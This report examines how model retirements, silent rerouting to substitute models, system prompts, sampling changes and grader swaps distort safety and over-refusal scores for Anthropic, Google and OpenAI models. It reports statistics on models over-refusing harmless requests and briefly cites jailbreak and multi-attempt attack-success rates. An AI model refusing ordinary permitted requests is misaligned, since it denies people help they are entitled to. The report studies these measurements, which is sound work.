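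In October 2025 Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 wrongly refused 0.02% of harmless requests. In the October 2026 results, the same model wrongly refused 3.05%, about 150 times the earlier rate. Haiku 5.5 refused 0.82% in the newer test.

Haiku 4.5 is a fixed snapshot, so its weights did not change in that year. Nearly all of the difference must come from how Anthropic tested it. The 2026 test included a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, while the 2025 test apparently used no system prompt. The questions were probably harder too. Anthropic introduced more difficult tests of its safeguards in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Haiku 4.5 refused 6% of a harder set of harmless requests, so new questions alone could produce a rise of this size. A different grader could also have changed the score.

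To find out how much each change contributed, a tester would need to vary one at a time. Leaving the grader aside, there are four combinations of questions and system prompt, and the two published figures fill only two of them:

| | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 questions** | 0.02% | ? |
| **2026 questions** | ? | 3.05% |

If Haiku 4.5 refused 2.5% of the 2026 questions without a system prompt, the new questions would account for about 2.5 points of the rise and the prompt for about half a point. If it refused 4%, the prompt would have reduced over-refusal. Both are plausible. The 6% result makes the questions more likely to be the main cause, but the two published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

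A deployer can fill in all four cells for its own tests as long as Anthropic serves Haiku 4.5. It would run its old and new questions with its old and new system prompts and grade all the answers with the same grader.

### Why the scores do not form a trend

On the test that both models took, Haiku 5.5 refused harmless requests about a quarter as often as Haiku 4.5. The published over-refusal rates are 4.26% for Haiku 3.5, 0.02% for Haiku 4.5 and 0.82% for Haiku 5.5, but the test changed between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, so the last two rates are not comparable. Comparing them anyway would make Haiku 5.5 appear to refuse harmless requests about 40 times as often as Haiku 4.5.

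| | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 test | 4.26% | 0.02% | – |
| October 2026 test | – | 3.05% | 0.82% |

Haiku 4.5 appears in both rows, so one might hope to use it to convert old scores into new ones. That requires an assumption about how the new test affects other models, and different assumptions give wildly different estimates for Haiku 3.5:

| Assumed effect of the new test | Estimated rate for Haiku 3.5 |
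|---|---|
| Multiplies every model's rate by the same factor | 4.26% × (3.05 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 650% |
| Adds the same number of points to every rate | 4.26% + 3.03 ≈ 7.3% |
| Shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount | ≈ 88% |

The first estimate is impossible. The third uses log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), a scale statisticians often use because it keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%, but it is still hard to believe that Haiku 3.5 would refuse 88% of harmless questions. The 7.3% looks more reasonable, but nothing in the data supports its assumption over the others. The conversion also starts from a rate of 0.02%, or about one refusal, so one more or one fewer would have changed the factor greatly. The only sound way to get Haiku 3.5's score on the new test would be to run the model on it, and Anthropic stopped serving that model eight months before it published the new results.

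Other scores from the two cards are just as easy to misread. On a benchmark that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. Comparing that 7.1% with Haiku 4.5's 2025 figure of 7.5% would hide the improvement, because the 2025 figure comes from a different test, which used attacks hidden in simulated email, Slack and shared documents.

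Comparing the old and new Claude Code results could mislead in the opposite direction, by making Haiku 5.5 look worse than Haiku 4.5. In the new test, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests and Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6%. In 2025, Haiku 4.5 had refused 99.2% with Anthropic's revised safety instructions and 69.4% without any instructions. The new test probably ran without those instructions, since Haiku 4.5's new score is close to its 2025 score without any. Anthropic had also increased the number of malicious requests from 49 to 61.

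Anthropic changed its tests repeatedly between the two Haiku cards. After introducing harder questions in February 2026, it added a separate test on disordered eating in April, according to *Section 8*, a summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview. The same summary attributes a 30-point rise in one self-harm score to updated graders. In June Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance for the Claude Sonnet 5 card, and in July it introduced a new set about elections for Claude Opus 5.

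These changes make sense because Haiku 3.5 had already given a harmless response to 99.72% of harmful requests on the old test, which left little room to tell better models apart. Haiku 5.5 scored 99.71% on the new test, but because the tests differ, the nearly equal scores don't show that the models are equally safe. Anthropic properly reported new results for Haiku 4.5 when it compared that model with Haiku 5.5. A deployer that improves its own test set needs to do the same, and can only do so before the old model's retirement date. Keeping some of the old questions unchanged is also worth the small effort, because a sudden change in Haiku 4.5's score on them can reveal a mistake in the new setup.

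### How the system prompt moves the baseline

Anthropic now reports many results twice, once for the API with no added instructions and once for claude.ai with its standard system prompt. The clearest example is a test of two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and its successor, Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic gave them 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides. Another Claude model graded whether the two answers were similar in depth and quality, and whether they acknowledged other points of view.

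| Measure and setup | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed, API | 86.2% | 97.9% |
| Even-handed, claude.ai | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| Acknowledges other views, API | 45.7% | 41.4% |
| Acknowledges other views, claude.ai | 52.9% | 60.2% |

Sonnet 5.5 scores nearly 12 points higher than Sonnet 5 on even-handedness through the API, but only about 3 points higher on claude.ai, because the system prompt there had already made up for much of Sonnet 5's weakness. On acknowledging other views, Sonnet 5.5 does slightly worse than Sonnet 5 through the API but better on claude.ai. A newspaper that builds a tool on the API and relies on the claude.ai result would therefore wrongly expect an improvement.

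A system prompt can also make a model do worse. With the claude.ai prompt, Haiku 4.5 handled 87% of the election conversations properly, compared with 93% without it. Anthropic doesn't give the number of conversations in its summary, so the gap could be partly chance. But Anthropic found that the claude.ai prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. Adding careful instructions may therefore not make a model safer on every topic.

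Anthropic sometimes uses the system prompt to fix a problem in a new model. Claude Fable 5, a large model from June 2026, did worse than earlier models in some tests on suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the claude.ai system prompt. Such updates do not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Developers who used Fable 5 through the API therefore still got the regressions, unless their own instructions happened to correct them.

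The claude.ai prompt for a single model also changes over time. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* lists dated revisions, the latest from 9 November 2026, eleven days after the model left the picker for most individual users. In that revision, the rules on weapons tell the model to judge the conversation as a whole, to stop if its answers add up to a weapon design even when each step seemed minor, and not to treat earlier help as a reason to continue. These rules address the gradual kind of conversation in which Haiku 5.5 declined, but the API does not include them by default.

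Other rules in the prompt would raise a measured over-refusal rate. If a parent asks through the API, with no instructions, how much of a common painkiller to give a four-year-old, Haiku 4.5 might state a dose. Under the November prompt, it must not give any amount for a child unless the product's label is in the conversation, and should otherwise suggest a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Teams might disagree on whether that answer is an unnecessary refusal or correct caution. The prompt also forbids the model to explain malicious code, even for education, so a computing student's harmless question could be refused on claude.ai and answered through the API.

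A deployer can copy Anthropic's published text into its own system prompt, but some of the rules will suit its product poorly, and the result won't exactly match claude.ai. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A deployer should save the full system prompt with each set of its own baseline results, because a date or a label such as "production prompt" isn't enough to repeat the test.

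### The end of temperature zero

The last change in the setup concerns randomness. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all possible tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, the likeliest token's probability approaches 100%, so the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Two related settings limit the draw to the likeliest tokens. Top_k keeps a fixed number of them, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

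Anthropic removed all three settings in the API version of 21 October 2026, and a request that includes any of them now returns a 400 (bad request) error. Earlier API versions still accept them for Haiku 4.5 but allow only the defaults for Haiku 5.5. Setting top_k to 1 would have had the same effect as a temperature of zero, so removing all three also prevents that workaround. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead, which can change what the model tends to write but can't remove the randomness.

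Comparing old results at temperature zero with new ones at the default setting can be misleading. Suppose Haiku 4.5, at a temperature of 1, begins its response to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time and with a harmful answer 10% of the time. At temperature zero it always refuses, so the old baseline records no failures. If Haiku 5.5 fails on the same request 5% of the time at the default setting, it looks worse than the old model even though it fails half as often. The error can also go the other way. If Haiku 4.5 begins with the harmful answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it fails every time at temperature zero.

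A team with such a baseline can still fix this by running Haiku 4.5 at both settings through an earlier API version. The run at zero checks whether the old results still hold, and the run at the default gives figures to compare with Haiku 5.5. At the default setting, the team should run each request several times, as in Anthropic's coding test, and compare the share of runs that fail. Counting a request as failed if any run fails would make the score depend on the number of runs. A request with a 10% failure rate would be counted as failed 10% of the time with one run but 65% of the time with ten (1 − 0.9^10).

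Haiku 5.5 also has an adjustable effort level, which earlier Haiku models lacked, that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Developers who turned on extended thinking in Haiku 4.5 set a token budget instead, so no effort level is an exact match. It is most useful to test the level the product will use, with a second run at any level the software might switch to to save money or time.

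## Gemini 2.5 Flash and requests answered by a different model

Since 1 December 2026, Google's API has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Requests for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to the release notes that Releasebot copies, Google announced both changes on 2 November and confirmed them on 1 December. It had not reversed either by 3 December. Requests for Anthropic's retired Haiku models return an error, but Google's old model names still work, so a company that missed the notice may be running a chatbot on a model it has never tested.

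### How Google's plan changed

Flash is Google's fast, mid-priced line, and Flash-Lite is the lighter line below it. In June 2026 Google gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for 2.5 Flash and recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash, not Flash-Lite, as its replacement. Google removed both the date and the recommendation on 3 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. Google (2026) stated in its changelog on 18 September that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available "until further notice", but only to developers who had already used them.

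Google deprecated 2.5 Flash 45 days later, which left 29 days before the switch. A team that had put off its comparison tests because of the September entry had to run them in those 29 days. An outside tester who had never used 2.5 Flash could not run them.

On 8 October Google announced, without prior notice, that it was already sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and those for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. It had released 3.7 Flash only eight weeks earlier. In June, by contrast, it had simply shut down its Gemini 2.0 models. On Google Cloud, its platform for business customers, a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 error. Deployers therefore can't assume that Google will handle the next retirement the same way as the last.

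### One request under each policy

Suppose a phone company's support chatbot uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 2 a.m. on 1 December, a customer asks it how to get into the voicemail of their father, who has just died. Most people who ask this are grieving relatives, but a few want to snoop.

If Google had shut the model down, the chatbot's server would have received a 404 error in response to the message. The customer would have seen an apology or reached a human agent. Every other conversation would have failed too, so an alarm on the error rate would have gone off within minutes. The error message also gives the cause. The forum post *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* (2026) includes a developer's log lines from 18 June with the code "404 NOT_FOUND" and a note that gemini-2.0-flash-lite was no longer available.

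Even a hard failure can go unnoticed for a while. That developer used 2.0 Flash-Lite as a fallback, and Google had shut it down 17 days before those log lines. The developer seems to have found out only when the main model failed too.

Under rerouting, Google passes the voicemail question to 3.5 Flash-Lite and returns the answer as usual, without an alert. That answer might be a refusal where 2.5 Flash would have explained what bereaved relatives can do. The chatbot's log probably still records gemini-2.5-flash, because software often logs the model it requested. Anyone who later investigates a complaint about the answer would wrongly blame 2.5 Flash.

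| Where to look | After a shutdown | After a reroute |
|---|---|---|
| Error log | 404 errors from the first request | Little or nothing unusual |
| Model name in the chatbot's own log | Old name, next to an error | Old name, now wrong |
| Model version in Google's reply | No answer to inspect | Should show the new model, if the team saves this field |
| Response times and token counts | Drop to zero | Shift on 1 December |
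| Refusal rate | No answers to count | May shift on 1 December |
| Bill | Charges stop | Same price per token |

The bill may not show that a different model answered. Google charges the new model's rates, but 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, the same as 2.5 Flash. The total will therefore change only if the new model uses more or fewer tokens, although TecAdmin (2026), in a guide for developers, warned that the switch in rates would change costs.

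Rerouted requests can still fail. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* documentation, the model rejects requests that set a penalty for repetition or end with the start of a reply for the model to continue. It ignores a custom temperature without returning an error. An application could therefore lose a minor feature to a visible error while its main chat changes unnoticed.

Rerouting can also spoil a team's comparison of the old and new models. A tester who calls both model names after 1 December will compare 3.5 Flash-Lite with itself and conclude that nothing has changed. According to the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, Google had told cloud customers that 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" on its cloud platform in October, so some of them may still be able to run the original model.

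### Which safety settings carry over

The chatbot's system prompt is part of each request, so the new model receives it unchanged. Any classifier that the phone company runs itself also stays in place. Developers can send thresholds with a request that set how readily Google's own filters block categories such as harassment or dangerous content. These thresholds probably still apply, because Google lists no change to them among the differences that can break existing code, but it doesn't promise this. A request without thresholds gets the new model's defaults. In either case, a team should check the thresholds against the new model's answers.

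The amount of thinking is the setting most likely to change. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite thinks as little as possible unless the developer asks for more, and it uses named levels instead of the token budgets that 2.5 Flash accepted. The amount of thinking can affect safety as well as quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) compares that model with its predecessor, both with and without thinking. Thinking made the newer model 2.5 percentage points worse on text safety but 5.2 points better on image safety.

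### Safety scores in Google's model cards

Google publishes a model card, a short report on a model's design and test results, with each release. The safety section gives automated test results as percentage-point changes from an earlier model. Three of the tests measure how often answers break Google's policies on topics such as hate speech, dangerous instructions and bad medical advice. The others cover the tone of refusals and, in newer cards, unjustified refusals (over-refusal).

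The table's figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card (2026). A plus sign means a worse result in every row except tone.

| Test | 2.5 Flash preview, April 2025, against 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash final version against 2.0 Flash | 3.5 Flash-Lite against 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text violations | +4.1 | +8.7 | −8.14 |
| Violations in other languages | −0.49 | +1.55 | −0.92 |
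| Image violations | +9.6 | +12.9 | 0 |
| Tone | +10.1 | +12.7 | +3.04 |
| Unjustified refusals | – | – | +5.32 |

The April 2025 preview of 2.5 Flash broke Google's policies more often than 2.0 Flash did, on both text prompts and questions about images. The final version did worse still. Google doesn't give the underlying rates, so a rise of 8.7 points could mean a jump from 1% to 9.7% or one from 30% to 38.7%, which would be far less alarming for a deployer.

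Google DeepMind explained that it had trained the model to follow instructions more closely, and that new models were more willing to engage with prompts that older ones may have wrongly refused. The model's score for following instructions safely rose by 33.5 points, which fits that account. The company also had people review the flagged answers, and they concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either the automated grader's mistakes or "not egregious". They found that the cases that were not egregious mostly involved sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative writing, such as historical fiction.

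This is plausible, but Google doesn't report how many answers fell into each group. The change may suit a historical novelist but might not suit a homework app for children. If grader mistakes explain much of a rise in violations, they could also explain some of a later fall. A separate team at Google tested the model with prompts hidden from its developers and found its safety similar to that of 2.0 Flash. This is better support, though Google gives no figures for that test either.

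With 3.5 Flash-Lite the trade-off was reversed. Text violations fell by 8.14 points, while unjustified refusals rose by 5.32. Google DeepMind calls this rise "slight" and attributes it to the model being more likely to refuse on sensitive topics. In a support chatbot, the difference would show up on borderline requests like the voicemail question.

None of these figures compares 3.5 Flash-Lite with 2.5 Flash, whose requests it now answers. Google compared 3.5 Flash-Lite with 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) card compares that model with 2.5 Flash-Lite. Adding the two text results would put 3.5 Flash-Lite 9.3 points below 2.5 Flash-Lite, but Google warns that its tests change from card to card, and 2.5 Flash-Lite is a different model from 2.5 Flash.

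The only link between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite is a sentence in the 3.1 Flash-Lite card, where Google reports that specialists who tried to provoke harmful answers found safety "similar or improved" compared with 2.5 Flash. The same sentence appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which uses 2.5 Flash for comparison throughout, so Google may have copied it into the 3.1 Flash-Lite card by mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is probably no less safe than 2.5 Flash on text, but it is unclear whether it refuses more harmless requests.

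Google was more confident about quality, promising developers "zero drop in output quality" in an August email quoted in Nervli's forum post, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement for Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026). Nervli had tried the new model for a few days and found it unreliable as a research assistant, partly because it tended not to search the web. This is only one user's experience, but test scores also gave some reason to doubt the promise. 3.1 Flash-Lite, on which Google based the new model, scored 40.6% on a set of factual accuracy tests where 2.5 Flash scored 50.4%. Factual errors can do harm without breaking any of Google's content policies, for example when a support chatbot makes up a refund rule.

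The October reroute from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash is the clearest example of users being moved without warning to a model that had tested worse on safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) card, published in September, reports that violations in languages other than English were 5.4 points higher than for 3.7 Flash. English-only tests would probably have missed this, since text violations overall fell by 0.4 points. A company using 3.7 Flash to serve Spanish speakers was switched to 3.8 Flash on the day Google announced the change. The other reroute that day, from 3.5 to 3.6 Flash, was more favourable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card reports better content safety than 3.5 Flash, both in English and in other languages.

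### Rerouting by other companies

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs open models for customers on its Workers AI service. On 30 May 2026 it began sending requests for Kimi K2.5, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to the newer and more expensive Kimi K2.6. In *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI*, Cloudflare had postponed the change by 20 days and asked customers to check the new model's price and capabilities first, but it didn't mention safety tests.

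Cloudflare withdrew 17 other models on the same day, many of them small, and named no substitutes. It probably named none because, unlike Kimi K2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 has no obvious successor of similar size. Customers who used the small models had to choose a replacement themselves, which is more work but makes them look at what they are getting.

A company between the provider and the deployer can also reroute requests. Retell AI, whose customers build automated phone agents, moved agents on 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash on 2 May 2026 because it expected Google to shut the older model down in June. In *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, a customer called aamran complained that an agent with prompts written for 2.5 Flash no longer worked properly. Retell's staff replied that the two models follow instructions differently and that the prompts might need adjusting. Google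 kept 2.5 Flash running until December, so the customer lost seven months that could have been used to adjust the prompts.

Retell at least chose a model, Gemini 3 Flash, that Google had tested against 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind found that text violations were 3.1 points lower and unjustified refusals 10.4 points lower with the newer model. The agent still misbehaved, which average safety scores couldn't rule out because they don't measure how well a model follows one company's instructions.

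### Whether rerouting is better than failing

The case for rerouting is that it keeps applications running when nobody is watching them. TecAdmin points out that the code still using 2.5 Flash is mostly code that nobody has looked at for a while. When such an application fails, it may stay down for days. In July 2026, requests for 2.5 Flash began to return 404 errors months before the published shutdown date, and a developer in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported an application that was "completely offline". An outage can also be a safety problem, for example if an application that screens a forum for threats lets everything through when the model doesn't respond.

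The case against answering requests with a different model is that the deployer remains responsible for the answers but no longer decides which model writes them. A substitute would also break promises that some deployers have made. The developer of a Canadian family wellness app told Google that its data had to be processed in Canada, but Google Cloud offers processing for 3.5 Flash-Lite only in the US and the EU. For that app, returning an error is much better than processing the request outside Canada.

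Rerouting is the better default for a tool that tags photos or drafts product descriptions. For a product that talks to people in distress, gives medical information or moderates posts, returning an error is safer if the deployer has a backup, such as a human agent or a second, tested model. Google could provide most of the benefits of both approaches by letting each customer choose, as Microsoft does on Azure. It could also return errors for a few announced hours before rerouting begins, so that someone notices the coming change while the old model is still available.

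Until then, deployers can raise the error in their own software. It can compare the model version in each reply with the one they tested and hand the conversation to the backup when the two differ. Before relying on this check, they should send one request to a model that Google has already rerouted and see which model name the reply contains.

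## GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and the classifiers and graders built on them

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano in its API on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Unlike Google, OpenAI will not redirect requests for these models to another model, so any script still using an old model name will get an error, as TecAdmin warned developers.

Many companies use these cheap models to label users' messages as harmful or to score another model's answers in a safety test. When a model used this way is retired, its replacement may judge the same text differently.

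### The schedule and the replacements

OpenAI now sells its main models in three tiers. Sol is the flagship, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI recommends these replacements for the small models:

| Retiring model | Shutdown date | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| GPT-5 nano | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
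| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini has changed twice since the company announced the model's retirement in June. At that time, developers in the forum thread *Clarification needed* were considering GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed GPT-5.6 Terra by August and GPT-6.1 Terra by November. A team that ran its comparison in June therefore tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommends. The team can still move to GPT-5.4 mini, which has no shutdown date yet, but it may have to repeat the work sooner than if it moved to GPT-6.1 Terra.

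Price may lead companies away from the recommended model. The developer who started that thread runs high-volume classification on GPT-5 mini and was worried about the cost of GPT-5.4 mini. Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, compared with $0.25 and $2 for GPT-5 mini. A company that labels a million messages a day, with 300 input tokens and 5 output tokens per message, would pay $85 a day for GPT-5 mini, $325 for Terra and $32.50 for Luna. TecAdmin suggests trying Luna first for this kind of work. That would save money, but the company would then need safety results for Luna, whatever OpenAI has published about Terra.

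Those sums assume that the model doesn't reason before it answers, but both replacements reason by default, at medium effort. GPT-4o mini had no reasoning step. The GPT-5 models had a "minimal" effort setting that Terra and Luna lack, so a team whose baseline used that setting should test both "none" and "low".

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI published its safety results for Luna on 22 September in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The appendix compares Luna with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, but not with GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is with GPT-5.6 Luna, the previous model in the same tier.

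| Test, without OpenAI's production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | 92.6% | 96.2% |
| Harmless biology requests not over-refused | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| Cybersecurity safety score in ordinary chat | 98.6% | 95.1% |

Dual-use requests concern work that could help or harm, such as growing a virus for a vaccine study. GPT-6 Luna is safer on these and on the severe requests, but its over-refusal rate on harmless biology questions rose from 1.1% to 4.2%. On cybersecurity chats, it fell 4.9 points short of a perfect score, up from 1.4. OpenAI calls both changes modest, though it was comparing Luna with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The changes might be significant for a company that runs a forum for security researchers.

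Luna also refused far more jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training. It refused 73.8% of those about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had its attacking models write the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI also notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. That tendency could matter for moderation, because the company would get no label for a message about making poison if Luna declined to discuss it.

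Older published results don't fill the gap. OpenAI put its evaluations of the smaller GPT-5 models in an appendix to the GPT-5 system card, and it released GPT-4.1 without a system card (Daily AI Bites, *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report*, 2025). Where old scores exist, both OpenAI and Google warn against comparing them with new ones.

GPT-6.1 Terra has its own addendum. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Terra, not GPT-5 mini. On prompts chosen to cause errors, GPT-6.1 Terra's error rate was 16.7% at low reasoning effort, down from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 4.3% at maximum effort. A company that chooses low effort to save money should therefore not rely on results from the highest setting.

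OpenAI also places Terra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. These protections include automatically scanning conversations, blocking high-risk answers and more closely reviewing accounts that trigger too many alarms.

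A company that screens a hacking forum would send Terra suspicious text all day. Its requests should rarely produce a dangerous answer, since it asks only for a label, but testing a realistic batch before switching would be sensible. OpenAI lets API customers attach a safety identifier to each request, so that one user's behaviour is less likely to count against the whole account.

Even a recent test of a replacement model can go out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October, 37 days after launch. A team that tested Luna in September should rerun at least part of its test set.

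### A fine-tuned classifier stops with its base

Suppose a games company fine-tuned GPT-4o mini in 2025 to label harmful messages in players' chat. It uploaded 20,000 messages that its moderators had marked as harmful or harmless, and OpenAI trained a private copy of the model on them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists classification among the best uses of this method.

The company's classifier will stop on 14 January, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models. OpenAI has not always done this. According to a list a developer posted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, it shut down one GPT-3.5 snapshot in September 2024 but kept its fine-tuned copies running until 23 October 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found that OpenAI's page still carried a 2023 sentence saying that fine-tuned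 models were "not affected". The sentence applied only to that year's retirements, but someone searching the page could easily miss that.

The company keeps its 20,000 messages, the moderators' labels and its records of past decisions. It doesn't get the fine-tuned weights, which OpenAI holds. Having them would help only if the company could also run the old base model. Fine-tuning changes a base model's weights W to W + ΔW, and many systems store only ΔW, in a small file called an adapter. ΔW is useful only with the weights it was trained to modify. In another model, weights in the same positions have different functions, and the tables of weights may differ in size, so the company has to train again on its labelled messages.

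### Where to train the new one

A company can hardly fine-tune a replacement at OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning service. In May OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. A company that kept a classifier only as a backup could therefore have lost access. On 18 November, OpenAI's schedule still gave 6 January as the last day for everyone else. OpenAI has since moved this to 15 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), so customers had less than four weeks' notice of the change.

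The date makes little difference, though, because no model open to fine-tuning will be available for long. Among the models without a shutdown date in July, the developer's list in *Deprecation notice* marked only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as open to fine-tuning. OpenAI will now shut down all four on 14 January, so a classifier trained on the final day would last a month.

Companies could not easily have predicted these deprecations. On 7 October, Digital Matters was still describing the time left to retrain on a supported base model, and OpenAI deprecated those models a week later. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. The reply predicted six months' notice before any shutdown, but OpenAI gave three months.

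The replacements OpenAI recommended were also short-lived. It suggested GPT-5.4 nano as the new base for fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 nano, which stopped running on 23 October, but it will shut down GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027. A company that followed the advice has to move twice in just over five months.

The games company has several alternatives:

| Option | What it gains | What it gives up |
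|---|---|---|
| Give GPT-6 Luna written rules and a few examples | No training, low price | Most of what the old classifier learned from 20,000 decisions |
| Train GPT-4o mini again on Microsoft's cloud | Same base and same data, so probably the closest match | A lasting solution, since Microsoft will retire it too |
| Train an open model and run it in-house | No provider can withdraw it | Time and money spent on servers and security |
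| Use a hosted moderation service | Little to build | Control over the categories and the retirement date |

In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote on Microsoft's blog that the company was extending training on these models only for current customers, so a company that has only ever used OpenAI's own API might not qualify. Microsoft's list of models suitable for the same kind of training also includes Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. In response to OpenAI's April announcement, one developer planned to move to open or other more stable models instead of fine-tuning with OpenAI again. An open model seems the best long-term choice for a classifier that does one narrow job for years, if the company has the staff to run it.

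### Measuring the new classifier

Whichever option the company picks, it can't assume the old error rates still apply. A classifier can miss a harmful message or flag a harmless one, and a new model trained on the same data will make different mistakes. To measure them, the company needs messages that moderators have labelled and that it hasn't used for training. It should include recent ones, because players' slang has changed since 2025.

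The company should run the old classifier on the same test messages before 14 January and save each score, so it can look for new failures. These are easiest to overlook in rare categories. If the test set contains 2,000 harmful messages and only 20 of them are attempts to groom a child, missing four more of the 20 would lower the overall detection rate by 0.2 percentage points.

Training the new model on the old classifier's millions of logged decisions, instead of the moderators' 20,000, would provide far more data, but the model would also learn the old classifier's mistakes. If the company then tested it against the same logs, it would score very well for matching the old classifier's decisions, even where they were wrong.

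The company also needs to reset the threshold, because a score of 0.7 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. With GPT-4o mini, the company could use the probability the model gave to the word "harmful" as the score. It has to check that a replacement provides something similar at the reasoning setting it plans to use. If the replacement gives only a yes or no, the company can no longer lower the threshold to catch more threats while accepting a few more false alarms.

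### When the grader retires

Retiring a grader causes a subtler problem, because the test still runs and produces a new number. Researchers often used GPT-4 snapshots as graders in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI shut down one of the main ones, gpt-4-0613, on 23 October 2026. Its old scores are still readable, but a team adding a newer model to the same table has to use a different grader. Checking whether a grader is still available can take some care. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed gpt-4-1106-preview with two shutdown dates, 26 March and 23 October, and a developer reported in April that the model was already gone.

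OpenAI made existing tests in its Evals service read-only on 31 October and pointed users to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Teams that kept their graders in Evals can copy the instructions into Promptfoo, but graders that ran on GPT-4o mini will still need a new model in January.

How much the score moves depends on two properties of the grader. Let u be the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as unsafe. The unsafe rate that the team measures is

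m = u × s + (1 − u) × f.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers gives a measured unsafe rate of 2.8%. A new grader that catches 95% but wrongly flags 3% gives 4.8%. The measured rate has risen by about 70%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Nearly all of the rise comes from false alarms, because there are 49 safe answers for every unsafe one. When failures are rare, a small change in the share of safe answers wrongly flagged affects the measured rate much more than a small change in the share of unsafe answers caught.

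Changes of this kind affect real results. For example, Anthropic attributed a 30-point rise in a self-harm score to updated graders. OpenAI's results for Luna on HealthBench, which grades health answers against checklists, show the effect of changing only the scoring rule, because OpenAI reports each score with and without an adjustment for answer length.
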